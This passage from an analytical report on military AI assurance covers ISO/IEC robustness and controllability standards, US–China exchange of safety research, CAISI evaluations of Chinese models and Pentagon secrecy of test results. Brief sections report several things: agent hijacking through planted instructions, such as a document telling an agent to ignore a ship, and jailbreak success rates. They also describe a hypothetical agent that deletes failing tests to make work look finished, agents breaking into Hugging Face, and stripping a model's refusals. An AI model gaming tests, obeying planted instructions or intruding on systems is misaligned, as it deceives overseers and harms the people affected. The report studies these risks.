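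The workflow also doesn't supply the 90%. Users set their own criteria, which the people with a stake in the system must approve. Two air forces could therefore follow all six steps, get the same result of 85%, and reach opposite decisions. The document doesn't explain in detail how to obtain test data either.

The second part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods. Engineers describe the network mathematically, state a requirement and apply a method that may prove it. An example in ISO/IEC's 2022 draft concerns a picture that the network correctly labels as a car. The requirement is that the label stays the same when the picture turns by up to 5 degrees:

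f(R(x, a)) = "car" for every angle a from −5° to 5°,

where R(x, a) is the picture x rotated by a. A proof covers every angle in that range. The method can also produce a counterexample or an inconclusive result, like that of the quick range calculation on the two-neuron network earlier.

This requirement goes beyond the ε-limit on pixel changes, because even a small rotation can change many pixels by a large amount. But it applies to only one picture, and requirements covering all possible pictures are harder to write, according to the draft.

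The verification methods were already in open papers. The standard organises them by stage of a system's life and sets out what engineers should specify before they claim a result, including the range of inputs and the expected outputs. ISO/IEC JTC 1 also lists a third part, on statistical methods, among the committee's projects.

### Taking back control of a system

A military also has to know whether somebody can stop the system. The committee's earlier report on trustworthiness, TR 24028, described controllability as a property that helps people trust an AI system, but did not define it. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as TS 8200, sets two conditions for controllability. The system must show its state to a controller, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions.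 The controller can be a person or another external agent.

TS 8200 calls the places where a controller can act "control points", and the drone pilot's abort command would use one. Suppose the drone flies at 30 metres per second, the pilot takes 4 seconds to notice a wrong target and 1 second to respond, and the signal takes half a second to arrive. The drone covers 30 × 5.5 = 165 metres in that time. If the mistake becomes visible only in the last 165 metres, the abort command comes too late, and the drone needs further distance to turn away.

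According to TS 8200, transfers of control should ideally stay within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity. The engineer has to take measurements of pilots and radio links to work out what is reasonable for this drone.

TS 8200's definition of "out of control" fits weapons badly. It covers a system that is in an unsafe state and can't receive or carry out feasible instructions, and it lists interrupted communications as a possible cause. A drone designed to finish its attack despite jamming could therefore be out of control while doing what its maker intended. TS 8200 does allow for this, since it treats working as specified and being in a safe state as separate matters. An onboard monitor could act as the controller when the radio fails, but only for limits it can measure.

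### Who represents China?

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) is the country's national body. Its AI subcommittee, SAC/TC28/SC42, mirrors the international one. The secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). When the subcommittee first met in August 2020, more than 70 experts attended in person and another 300 online, according to SESEC (2020).

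The same subcommittee develops and revises China's national AI standards, so people who follow the international drafts can bring ideas from them directly into Chinese ones. A country may adopt an international text unchanged or alter it. Foreign readers would learn more from an altered version, because the changes would show where Chinese engineers disagreed or had different needs.

The international committee's business plan lists 19 posts. The United States and Ireland hold four each, and China holds one. Ning Sun of SAC convenes Working Group 5, on computational approaches.

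The Chinese-led group's projects include measuring performance on AI tasks, making training more efficient and building lightweight models. Performance measurement is useful for assurance, and smaller models may be easier to fit on drones. Other countries lead the groups closest to assurance. ISO/IEC's 2023 draft of TS 8200 came from the trustworthiness group, whose convenor and secretary represent Ireland, and two British convenors run the joint group on testing AI systems. The plan lists convenors but not the editors of individual documents, so China's share of the posts may understate how much its experts write.

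Larger counts of Chinese leadership in standards work cover much more than AI. SESEC's *SAC/TC28 Plenary Meeting* (2025) reports that China has driven 69 international standards in information technology since 2021. Li (2026), in *2025年我国标准国际化工作成效显著*, reports 285 Chinese-led ISO and IEC standards in 2025 alone, but these also cover fields such as smart grids and traditional medicine.

None of these counts separates military participants from civilian ones. SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* describes the 29 members of one Chinese delegation as experts from industry, academia and research institutions. That description would fit both a vision researcher from Beihang and an engineer at an arms company.

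### Buying a standard and helping to write it

A military laboratory can easily afford the 31-page first part of the robustness series, which ISO/IEC sells for 159 Swiss francs. Buyers get the agreed wording. Committee participants can also read the working documents, which ISO keeps behind a user account, and ask the people who wrote them what they meant. Organisations in liaison with the committee, including the aviation standards body EUROCAE, have access too.

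The introduction to the 2022 draft of the robustness standard included a sentence offering "recommendations and requirements" on using formal methods, but the published introduction omits it. Someone who only buys the standard can see the change if they find both versions, but not the reason for it. Perhaps an editor just wanted a tidier introduction. A participant in the standards work could look up the comments or ask why the sentence was removed.

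The reason for a standard's wording would sometimes be more useful than the wording itself. Suppose an expert proposes that testers rotate every image by 5 degrees, and another objects that a recogniser once passed this test but failed when the camera shook. The committee might delete the proposal, and then everyone in the meeting would know about a failure to look for that someone who bought the published standard wouldn't learn about from it.

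It is hard to judge how often this happens. Companies have commercial reasons not to describe their failures in front of competitors, and the committee's plenary meetings draw about 250 people. A participant probably learns less there than from a year on another country's test team, but more than from the published document.

Participants also shape the text of a standard. If Chinese experts help decide how it measures performance, Chinese companies can prepare early, and foreign companies may have to adopt the measure if customers ask for it. Other members benefit too, including American testers who use the measure.

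### Why American experts can talk to blacklisted companies

Some of the people in these meetings work for companies on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations under special export restrictions. An American engineer who explains controlled technology to one of them could break export law without shipping anything. Companies that feared this might stay away or keep quiet, leaving more of the drafting to others.

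The department made exceptions in several steps. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Rule to Remove Export Control Barriers for Standards-Setting Activities* (2024) reports that rules from 2020 and 2022 allowed the release of certain controlled technology for standards work, even when listed companies such as Huawei took part. The department went further in July 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) says the aim was to keep export controls from impeding American participation and leadership in legitimate standards work.

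Under the 2024 rule, the regulations do not apply to certain technology and software released for a "standards-related activity". Hogan Lovells' *BIS amends EAR to expand standards related activity exemptions* (2024) notes that this covers releases to all parties on the Entity List and that the rule also broadened the definition of such activity. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department, BIS Issues New Rule To Help Safeguard U.S. Role* (2024) explains that the release must concern a published standard or be made with the intention that the resulting standard will be published.

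This condition prevents two companies from calling a private technology transfer "standards work" when they never plan to publish a standard. But it requires only that they intend to publish the standard, not that the standard include every remark made while drafting it. The rule therefore seems to allow listed companies to learn some things during drafting that purchasers of the standard won't. That is a reasonable tradeoff if American absence would produce worse standards or ones that favour Chinese products. It would not justify sharing details of how a particular weapon fails, and a general AI standard doesn't need them.

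### Do standards pass on a way of working?

Standards can transfer assurance doctrine, meaning an accepted way to build confidence in a system. A team that follows these documents states its goals before testing, defines the conditions of use and plans how a person can intervene. The Pentagon framework of Kapusta and colleagues also relies on international standards, so Chinese and American testers could come to organise their evidence similarly. A shared definition of terms such as "out of control" would also help if the two governments ever discussed an accident.

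Sceptics can reply that the documents define terms and describe processes but give no pass marks or test results for any weapon. The six-step workflow supports this view, since two users can follow it correctly and accept very different error rates. A team can also complete all the required paperwork for a badly chosen test.

How much a military gains depends on what it already knows. The Academy of Military Science team that improved the Beihang camouflage would learn little from an overview of robustness methods, but a supplier without an established testing routine could learn much more. The Chinese experts whose writings CSET reviewed appeared to doubt the PLA's standards and testing practices, so the PLA may lack an orderly process, among other things. Process is also easier to copy than judgement, because an official can require suppliers to submit a testing protocol without knowing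 how to write a good one.

Participation in SC 42 doesn't show that the PLA has made that change. A Chinese military standard that repeated the workflow or the control definitions would be better evidence, as would a tender requiring suppliers to follow them. Even then, a foreign reader would not know the pass mark unless the PLA published it too.

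## What does the United States learn from Chinese safety research?

The best evidence that Americans learn from Chinese AI work is their study of Chinese models. U.S. government testers download the models, run them on their own servers and publish the results. Chinese safety papers also contain methods that American testers could use, but it is harder to tell how often they use them.

### What Chinese institutions publish

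Chinese research such as the Beihang camouflage work could help an American team test its own recogniser. Other Chinese institutions study the risks of large general-purpose models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which includes biological and chemical tests by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. An updated edition (2026) assesses five risks: cyber attacks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and models that copy themselves. The persuasion tests include models trying to persuade other models.

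In its research on uncontrolled AI, the laboratory concentrated on what it calls the "mis-evolution" of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Some agents save notes and collect new tools as they work. For example, an agent repairing software might find that deleting a failing test makes the job look finished, save this as a useful method and repeat it for months. Testing the agent on its first day would not reveal the problem, because it would not have developed yet.

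This matters to a military because many assurance rules require new tests when engineers retrain a model. Here the agent's behaviour changes while the weights stay the same, so a tester would also have to track the agent's memory and tools.

Other Chinese work deals with more immediate problems. A state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyber attacks, according to Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. The newsletter's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a standards report on agents that covers data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. The report proposes eight new standards, including one on security testing. An American tester could get a useful list of failures from the report without accepting any Chinese standard.

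Chinese institutions also publish frameworks for organising such tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) comes from Concordia and Z.AI, formerly Zhipu. People associated with a PLA cyber unit reportedly visited Z.AI, so a developer can contribute to public safety research while dealing privately with the military.

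These papers all come from institutions in China. A Chinese-born researcher at Carnegie Mellon is different, because American colleagues can work with that person every day and the university counts as American in publication statistics. Counting authors by surname or birthplace would therefore exaggerate how much the United States learns from China.

### Do American testers use the papers?

Citations are the easiest evidence of influence to find. The Emerging Technology Observatory reports that AI safety articles from Tsinghua average 56.5 citations and those from the Chinese Academy of Sciences average 50.9, both slightly above the American average. Many researchers evidently read this work, but the averages don't show how many of them are American, let alone how many work on defence projects.

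A Chinese test used in an American evaluation would be better evidence that the United States learns from Chinese safety research. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, describes its benchmarks in detail. It credits them to itself, OpenAI and American universities, and none to a Chinese institution. Some of the attacks CAISI used could still be Chinese work. It used 31 public attacks for taking over agents and 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, but it doesn't identify who created either set.

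CAISI used Z.AI's recommended settings and its prompt for mathematics questions, without which scores were 5–10% lower. It also reproduced Z.AI's published results on two benchmarks to check that it had set up the model correctly. This information was limited, but without it an evaluator might have mistaken a configuration error for a weakness in the model.

American and Chinese researchers also share some channels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI alongside contributors from American institutions. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory both refer to *Inspect*, the British evaluation software, so some of their common methods may have come from a third country.

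### What a downloaded model reveals

American evaluators control what they measure when they test a model on their own servers. An online service may filter out certain answers or change the model without notice. If a downloaded copy still gives a censored answer, the service's filter can't be the cause. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* concludes on this basis that DeepSeek's censorship appears to be built into the model. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, so an English-only test would have missed much of the problem.

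The security results are more useful to a military. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, covers agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running leading American models. The DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

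PLA units have sought to buy DeepSeek systems, so American officers could use CAISI's test results to guess how those systems might fail. For instance, a document planted where an AI agent doing intelligence work would read it might instruct the agent to ignore a particular ship. But CAISI tested the model that DeepSeek released, not a military version, and the PLA could retrain the model, filter its inputs or prevent it from acting on what it reads.

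CAISI's newer results are also a reason not to treat Chinese models as a single group. It tested GLM-5.2 against hijacking through emails, calendar events and documents. For each task, it picked the best public attack on one set of examples and measured it on another, so that luck in the selection would not inflate the result. None of the public attacks succeeded. Attacks that CAISI's software tailored to the model worked, but they needed more attempts than against other open-weight models and fewer than against closed American ones.

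To compare capabilities, CAISI combines many benchmarks with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of models together. If model B scores Δ points above model A, then on a given task

odds that B succeeds = 10^(Δ/400) × odds that A succeeds.

If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier and about as good at cyber tasks as one from four months earlier. CAISI put the usual American lead at roughly eight months in its assessment of DeepSeek V4.

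The American think tank CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese systems by their absolute capabilities, because knowing how many months they trail American systems reveals little about what they can do to a target today. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The model was well behind the best American ones, but its one success showed that it could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself.

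Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If one succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.3% to 45%. Scores can also vary between test runs or set-ups. On the same exploit-writing benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later.

### The House investigation

American companies also gain experience with these models by using them. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China described the PLA's interest in DeepSeek in a joint report that also examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding software. Their seven-month investigation drew on company documents, briefings and internal evaluation records. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that DoorDash had approved 25 Chinese model families and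 made significant use of them, while Anysphere had built its main coding model on one of Moonshot's.

The committees found that such use was widespread but hard to track, since anyone can download a model without dealing with its developer. They attributed its popularity to low cost, easy customisation and the lack of a competitive American alternative. They argued that Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent on its technology. Evidence about who uses the models doesn't establish that any of the three companies learned from Chinese safety research.

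The committees warned that Chinese models could behave differently from others in ways that ordinary evaluations might miss. They cited independent researchers who found that some models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive topic. They also noted that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyber attacks by itself, and that someone had cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

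In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) calls the discussion of specific risks to companies "a bit handwavy" because any AI system may have hidden security flaws. He is right that the warning isn't unique to China, but the insecure code is a more specific problem that evaluators can test. Random prompts may not mention sensitive topics, so a better test would give the model 500 coding tasks twice, once with a political reference and once without. If 20% of answers were insecure without the reference and 30% with it, the difference probably wouldn't be due to chance.

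DoorDash told the committees that it treated the models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. It also checked model files with cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. A matching hash shows that nobody altered the file after the developer published it, but it can't reveal a flaw that was already there. The committees found that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customer data to China (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026), but this doesn't make the code any safer.

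The committees made 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to evaluate them systematically. The government could do both if its laboratories can still download the models. But companies would gain less experience with them, and Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor already plans to explore phasing them out.

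### Language and access

Much of the Chinese work on frontier risks is available in English, so language is a smaller barrier there than in military writing. But there is a lot to read. By a rough estimate, 2,100 English-language safety articles with Chinese authors came out in 2024, or about 40 a week.

Public efforts to select and translate Chinese work are small. *ChinAI #343* describes the newsletter as "(sometimes) weekly translations" by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. The newsletter relies on readers' contributions. China AI Bulletin follows Chinese papers on alignment, robustness and evaluation, among other subjects. American intelligence agencies may translate far more for their own use, but a civilian test team wouldn't necessarily see it.

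Concordia's surveys also help, though Americans who rely on them are letting a Chinese organisation choose much of what they read. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier safety and identified 11 groups that wrote a substantial share of them. That is a manageable reading list, but it is a poor substitute for searching the Chinese literature directly, especially for applied work such as tests of target recognisers.

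China's restriction on foreign access to the CNKI database makes it harder to search for Chinese safety research. The restriction matters less for papers also posted in English than for those available only in Chinese journals. Restoring access would fill only part of the gap in what the United States can learn, because classified military research wouldn't appear in the database.

Translation can also hide a difference in meaning. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Chinese state's idea of AI safety includes the Communist Party's political goals. For example, a hypothetical safety benchmark might count how often a model refuses 60 dangerous requests and 40 politically sensitive questions. A model that refused 45 of the dangerous requests and all the political questions would score 85%, while one that refused every dangerous request but answered the political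 questions would score 60%. An American tester would probably prefer the second model, but would need separate scores for the two categories to identify it.

### Is the exchange balanced?

The exchange of published methods between the United States and China may be fairly even. China publishes more English-language papers on adversarial machine learning than the United States does, and American researchers can read them as easily as Chinese researchers read American ones. The exchange of military testing procedures favours China, because the Pentagon publishes detailed manuals and some of its testing software, while outsiders know the PLA's testing practices mostly from scattered articles.

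The United States has an advantage in studying how leading models fail because it can download many of China's best models, while Chinese evaluators have to reach most of the best American ones through their developers' services. Chinese companies have used that access on a large scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six of them of using the American models' answers to train their own. But this mainly transfers capability rather than knowledge of how the models fail.

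American testing of Chinese models also helps China. Z.AI hadn't published any results for GLM-5.2 on agent security or safeguards, so CAISI gave the company, and any PLA unit using the model, an independent assessment for free. CAISI kept some of its test questions private, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them, but a developer can still act on the published weaknesses.

The United States and China learn little about each other's working practices through open research. British and American evaluators tested Kimi K3 together, so they could compare how they investigated strange results. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a Chinese network, CnAISDA, that presents itself as a counterpart to the British and American institutes, but the Kimi K3 assessment doesn't name it as a partner.

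The American advantage may not last if other Chinese developers follow Alibaba in withholding weights, or if China adopts its draft export rules. CAISI would then have to test the models through their developers' services, if it could get access. Chinese readers would still have access to the Pentagon's manuals.

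## What assurance knowledge do militaries keep out of the open literature?

Militaries mostly withhold what they know about particular weapons, such as what a drone's camera records, when its recogniser fails and how low a score its owner will accept. The Pentagon publishes general guidance on testing AI but restricts many of the results. Outsiders can't measure how much it holds back, though official findings suggest that American testers know less about their own AI systems than the restrictions might imply.

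### What stays closed, and what a rival could do with it

The owner of the Ukrainian drone might hold thousands of pictures of enemy vehicles taken by the drone's own camera. A rival with those pictures could train a substitute recogniser that makes similar mistakes, and test camouflage on it instead of on a public model. The rival could also look for gaps in the pictures. If none shows a truck under a snow-covered net, the drone's recogniser has probably never learned to find one.

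Performance limits are easier to exploit. Suppose the drones' recogniser finds 90% of vehicles in daylight and 40% at dusk. A rival that knew these figures could move its trucks at dusk instead of repainting them.

Adversarial test results would save a rival the work of searching for an attack. If the owner's testers tried 200 camouflage patterns and three worked, the rival could print those three. Retraining the recogniser might make the patterns useless, but the pictures would keep some value for as long as the drone used the same camera.

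Testers also need models of enemy countermeasures, such as simulated decoys and jammers, which they may base on intelligence. If a rival obtained these models, it would learn which of its decoys the other side had noticed and how accurately it understood them. The rival could then redesign the decoys that had been noticed and keep using the others. It might also work out who or what had supplied the intelligence, which is a separate reason for secrecy.

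Incident records describe failures in service. A rival could use them to try to recreate the conditions that caused a failure, or to check its own drones for the same fault. They are probably the most useful closed material for a rival that wants to avoid accidents.

Finally, militaries may hide their acceptance thresholds, although Ukraine published its pass mark of two hits in three. If a drone broke off its attack whenever the recogniser's confidence fell below 0.7, a rival that knew this could protect a truck by lowering the confidence to 0.69, without having to make the truck invisible.

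### How the Pentagon marks a document

Three marking systems overlap. Classification covers information whose release could damage national security, and its levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) falls below these levels, but laws or government policies still require officials to protect it. Distribution statements specify who may receive a technical document, whether or not it is classified. The Department of Defense's *Distribution Statements on DoD Technical Information* (2023) defines six of them.

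| Statement | Who may receive the document |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone |
| B | US government agencies |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors |
| D | The Department of Defense and its contractors |
| E | The Department of Defense only |
| F | Only those whom the responsible office approves |

Distribution statements B to E must give a reason. DTIC's *Guide to Marking Documents* (2023), from the Pentagon's technical information centre, includes "test and evaluation" and "vulnerability information" among the permitted reasons. An older list, the Department of Defense's *Distribution Statements and Reasons* (2016), limited "vulnerability information" to insights not otherwise publicly available. By that definition, a published method of fooling recognisers wouldn't qualify, but a finding that the method fools a particular American drone could.

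The current rules make a similar distinction. Controlled technical information, a type of controlled unclassified information (CUI), has a military or space application. The category excludes information that is already public and general scientific and engineering principles that universities commonly teach. Contracted fundamental research normally gets distribution statement A, which allows public release, except in rare cases where it is likely to reveal how a military system performs.

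The strictest marking that any part of a document needs applies to the whole document. The Department of Defense therefore tells writers to put restricted material in a removable annex when they can, so that the rest can circulate more widely. A document that reaches a Pentagon information centre without a distribution statement automatically gets statement E, which closes it to the public.

*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a briefing for the Pentagon's developmental testing office, shows the markings on a public document. Its cover carries "Unclassified", the case number of the security review, and distribution statement A, which allows public release. The category for controlled unclassified information (CUI) is marked "n/a". The Department of Defense also put statement A on its February 2025 guidebook on testing AI.

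### Two versions of one test report

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), heads the independent Pentagon office that evaluates weapons under realistic conditions. In January 2022, DOT&E released its *FY 2021 Annual Report* in two versions, a public one and a controlled one that required an official access card. The acting director who planned the split wanted to give Congress details that "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs raising transparency concerns* (2021).

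The public version of the Pentagon report stated that it omitted information on 22 programmes. Breaking Defense's *New Pentagon report censors details on weapons programs’ performance, flaws* (2022) examined them. These four show what kind of information was withheld and what was published.

| Programme | In the public version | Only in the controlled version |
|---|---|---|
| CH-53K helicopter | A description and a list of test events | Handling in bad flying conditions, load capacity, reliability and survivability |
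| Ford-class aircraft carrier | Some flaws in the launch and arresting gear | How well the combat system detects, tracks and defeats threats |
| KC-46A tanker | A statement that it faced "several challenges" in meeting survivability requirements | Further details and the office's recommendation |
| MH-139 helicopter | Concerns about the cabin layout and limits on some take-offs | Other problems with suitability and survivability |

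These weren't tests of AI, but a report on the drone could follow the same pattern. The test dates would be public, but only readers with an access card could see the hit rate at dusk.

Some information in the controlled version would have been of little use to an enemy. For example, the office withheld details about delays to shipboard testing of the Fire Scout, a naval drone. The armed services decided which facts about their own weapons to control, so they could also use the marking to avoid embarrassment. The Department of Defense rules on distribution statements do not by themselves authorize officials to withhold unclassified evaluations of how equipment performs, so officials would need an exemption under other rules.

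The marking also didn't keep the document from the public. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an American watchdog group, obtained the controlled version, and the trade publication Inside Defense posted it. POGO's *F-35 Program Stagnated in 2021 but DOD Testing Office Hiding Full Extent* used it to explain an already public finding about the fighter's availability. Availability had risen only temporarily, partly because officials had rushed spare parts to some units. An enemy could learn from this that attacking the supply of parts might ground more aircraft. But even the controlled version mentioned "significant operational deficiencies" without describing them, because they were classified.

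DOT&E returned to a single public report the following year. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023) describes what this revealed about the Army's IVAS combat goggles. The public had received no performance details on them in 2022. Now it learned that most soldiers in a test had reported at least one symptom, such as dizziness or eyestrain, and that soldiers complained they couldn't tell friend from foe. The director defended both decisions, arguing that two versions had allowed the office to tell Congress more, while a single one complied with the spirit and letter of the law.

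### The reports that disappeared in 2026

DOT&E released its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to the public in March 2026. On 30 July the office removed the links to its annual reports from the past 25 years. An official justified the removal by saying that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

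The concern is reasonable. A report that a radar overheats may be harmless by itself, but software could compare 25 years of such remarks and find a fault that recurs across several ships. However, the removal came too late to keep the old reports from anyone who had wanted them. POGO found that many files still opened at their direct addresses on 17 August, and it posted its own copies online. Restricting future reports would keep more information from rivals, but also from voters.

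It may also be illegal. A letter released by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) quotes the law on DOT&E, which requires an unclassified version of the annual report without dissemination controls. POGO cites another law that requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress on a public website. One critic told Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, that DOT&E had already weakened the reports so much that readers could no longer tell which weapons were succeeding.

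### Incident records

Civilian AI companies have sometimes described their failures quickly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and OpenAI and outside investigators published reports in August. Hugging Face could have described the break-in even if OpenAI had kept quiet. But if a military drone attacks the wrong truck on a closed test range, the only witnesses may work for the military or its contractor.

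The Pentagon has planned to collect cases of AI failure. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong* (2023) described an AI Incident Repository that would help developers learn from them, but at the time even the department's staff couldn't use it.

In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a broader programme for reporting AI incidents at the Pentagon. Brown (2026), in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD*, points out that no federal programme comprehensively monitored such incidents. The draft covered AI systems that cause unintended harm, act outside approved limits or lose much of their performance, as well as exploitable weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Military staff and contractors could make protected reports, and the department would circulate the lessons. The draft included procedures to protect classified and proprietary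 details, so most readers of the full reports would probably be inside the department. The subcommittee drafted the programme for the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

### Estimating what outsiders can't see

The controlled version of the FY 2021 report was unusually easy to study because the public version marked where material was left out. Other documents reveal almost nothing about their contents. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2025) has a public web page with a title, a date and a notice that no redacted version is available. The title shows only that a classified annex to a defence bill called for the evaluation, so a reader can't tell whether the evaluation concerned AI, missiles or something else.

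Declassified test reports may still be closed to the public. Under the Pentagon's rules, a distribution statement stays in force after declassification until the responsible office changes it. A declassified document with no statement gets statement E, which restricts it to the Defense Department, until somebody reviews it. Titles and abstracts are easier to find because writers should make them suitable for public release when practical.

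Budgets can show how much a military could possibly know. Suppose a budget document reveals that a programme paid for 60 test flights, each with one attack. If the drone hit its target in 48 of them, its measured hit rate would be 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 60) ≈ 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

An outsider who knew about the 60 flights but not the 48 hits would still know that the owner couldn't have got a precise hit rate from them. If the programme divided the flights evenly among six kinds of weather, it would have only ten for each. Procurement notices offer similar clues. For example, the Chinese notice that specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range shows what somebody wanted to practise, but not how well the practice went.

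A statistician might try to estimate the total number of hidden reports from two partial lists. If a leak contains n₁ reports, auditors cite n₂, and m appear in both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

With 40 leaked reports, 50 cited by auditors and 10 in both, the estimate is 200. But the formula assumes that the lists are independent and that every report is equally likely to appear in each. Leakers and auditors both tend to look for troubled programmes, so the lists would overlap more than independent ones and the estimate would be too low. It would also miss any programme too secret for either group to reach. Even a correct total would count a two-page memo the same as a thousand hours of flight data.

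### How much is there to hide?

Militaries may have less hidden assurance knowledge than outsiders assume, because their own testing of AI is immature. Several official or Pentagon-supported sources suggest this. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), an article from DOT&E, judges many of AI researchers' methods inadequate for Pentagon programmes, because one organisation builds the system and another has to test it. Pomales and Charnetzki urge the department to test systems throughout their lives instead of treating testing as a single event. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical scores may not correspond directly to operational performance, and recommends revising the measures as a system develops.

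In its FY 2025 report, DOT&E called for "significant and sustained investments" in test facilities, partly so that testers could imitate threats that use AI. A rival that stole the US military's existing models of enemy countermeasures might therefore find large gaps in them.

The office has also lost many of its staff. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, shows that after the defence secretary ordered cuts, DOT&E had 30 authorised civilian positions in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. According to the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, the auditors warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", which would not be military secrets because nobody would have recorded them.

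Even when test data exist, testers may be unable to access them. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit contractor, manages the Pentagon's raw test data. DOT&E staff told GAO that they had no access to the central collection for about two months after the cuts ended the institute's support for their office.

This evidence is limited because most of it concerns weapons testing in general, and an office that says it needs better facilities is also making a case for money. DOT&E oversees only some programmes, so a secret drone project could have an excellent test team that never appears in its reports. Developers and military units may also hold extensive flight footage and failure logs without organising them into an assurance case. The evidence is therefore stronger for gaps in the Pentagon's testing system than for a shortage of raw data.

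Immature testing does not protect a weapon from an enemy either. If the drone's owner never tested it at dusk, a spy has no report to steal, but a rival whose trucks keep surviving at dusk could infer the weakness before the owner discovers it.

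## Can a military learn assurance from papers alone?

A military can probably learn most methods of testing AI from papers and code, but papers are a poor way to learn to judge whether a test is good enough to rely on. Much of that judgement is tacit knowledge, which people pass on mainly by working together. The main studies of tacit knowledge concern lasers, crystals and nuclear weapons, so their findings may apply only partly to software.

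### Why a published laser was hard to copy

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a powerful new gas laser, the TEA laser, which it had kept classified for two years. *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, follows other laboratories' attempts to copy it. Collins liked the case partly because it was easy to tell whether a copy worked. Someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. But no laboratory succeeded using only written sources, or with advice from a go-between who had never built one.

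Collins explained one reason in Physics Today's *Q&A*. The laser needs an electrical pulse too short for an arc to form in the gas. A capacitor supplies the pulse through a wire, and the pulse lasts roughly

T = π√(LC),

where C is the capacitance and L is the inductance, the wire's tendency to oppose changes in current. Suppose C is 20 nanofarads and every 10 centimetres of wire adds 0.1 microhenries. With a 10-centimetre wire, the pulse lasts about 140 nanoseconds. With a 90-centimetre wire, it lasts about 420. A circuit diagram shows the wire as a line of no particular length, so people who worked from the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench and used too long a wire. Visitors to a working laser had seen a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built one too.

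Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a much longer delay. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals vibrate for an exceptionally long time. The size of the vibration after time t is

A(t) = A₀e^(−πft/Q),

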